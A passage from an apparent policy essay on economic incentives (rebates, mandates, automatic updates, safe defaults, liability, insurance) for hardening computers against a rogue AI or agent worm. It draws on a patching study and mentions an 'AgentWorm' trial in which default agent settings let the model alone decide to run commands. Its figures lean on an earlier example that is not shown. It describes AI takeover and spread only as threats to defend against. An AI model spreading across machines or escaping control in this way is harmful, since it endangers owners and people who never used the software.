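*Network Software Security and User Incentives* (August and Tunca, 2006) compares four policies on patching: leaving the choice to users, making patching mandatory, paying users a rebate for patching, and taxing use of the software. In an earlier summary of the work, Tunca describes a market that settles into two groups, users who patch and users who keep running the software unpatched, which makes the network less safe for everyone. For commercial software with high security risks and high patching costs, a rebate was best for both the vendor's profit and society as a whole.

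In the example above, a government rebate of half the $1,000 would raise coverage from zero to 72% among owners who put the chance of an outbreak at 10%. Reaching 80% would be much harder, because the risk to an unhardened host vanishes at that threshold, and owners would then have no reason to pay any remaining cost. Only a rebate of the full $1,000 would bring coverage to 80%.

One argument for spending public money on hardening is that it would also protect against threats other than rogue AI. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* argues that defences able to stop a superintelligent AI from doing harm would also stop people who used one to seize power. Even much weaker hardening would protect owners from ordinary criminals, so a government could justify the spending without being sure that a rogue AI was coming.

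Tunca's summary of this research calls patching mandates "not helpful" and says they generally reduce vendors' profits. Government Technology explains that the mandates were clauses in the user's contract, and that installing patches takes users time and money. A user who finds patching too burdensome may give up the software. This result may not carry over to rogue AI, because August and Tunca studied the users of a piece of software, whereas a hijacked machine that helped a rogue AI survive could harm people who had never used the software.

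A mandate would also be easier to enforce on a few hundred cloud providers and software suppliers than on millions of computer owners. These companies are often hubs, so hardening them reduces R the most. Mandates make the most sense for measures that protect others but not the owner, such as limits on outgoing connections.

Automatic updates avoid the problem by taking the decision away from owners. Patching then takes owners almost no effort, so coverage no longer depends on how likely they think an attack is. The main danger is that a bad update reaches everybody at once. In 2024, according to Gulf News, a faulty update from a security company grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world. Vendors can reduce this risk by sending each update to a small group first, but everyone else then stays vulnerable for longer. Updates also can't fix reused passwords or many carelessly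 chosen settings, which the Toronto worm also exploited.

Safe default settings, like automatic updates, can protect computers without requiring their owners to act. In OpenClaw, owners have to switch on the tool isolation that stopped the worm in the *AgentWorm* trials. By default, the agent's language model alone decides whether to run a command. If OpenClaw's developers turned isolation on by default, they could protect many of its more than 40,000 active installations. Some owners would probably switch it off, since an agent that can change less is less useful.

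Liability would make owners pay for the harm their machines do to others. In the example, an owner who had to pay for all 1.9 infections would spend $1,000 to prevent them. But it is hard to prove who infected whom, especially among agents that share a message board or documents. Courts could instead hold the software vendor responsible for the flaw, but owners would then have less reason to install the patch. *A Comparative Analysis of Software Liability Policies* notes that many owners already leave patches uninstalled because testing and installing them is expensive.

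Liability also depends on the responsible party being able to pay. A small company whose server helped start an outbreak costing billions would go bankrupt long before it had compensated the victims, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it little more reason to be careful than the threat of losing its business. Compulsory insurance could help, because the insurer would have a reason to check that the server was hardened before an outbreak. It would still miss owners who have forgotten that they have a server to insure.
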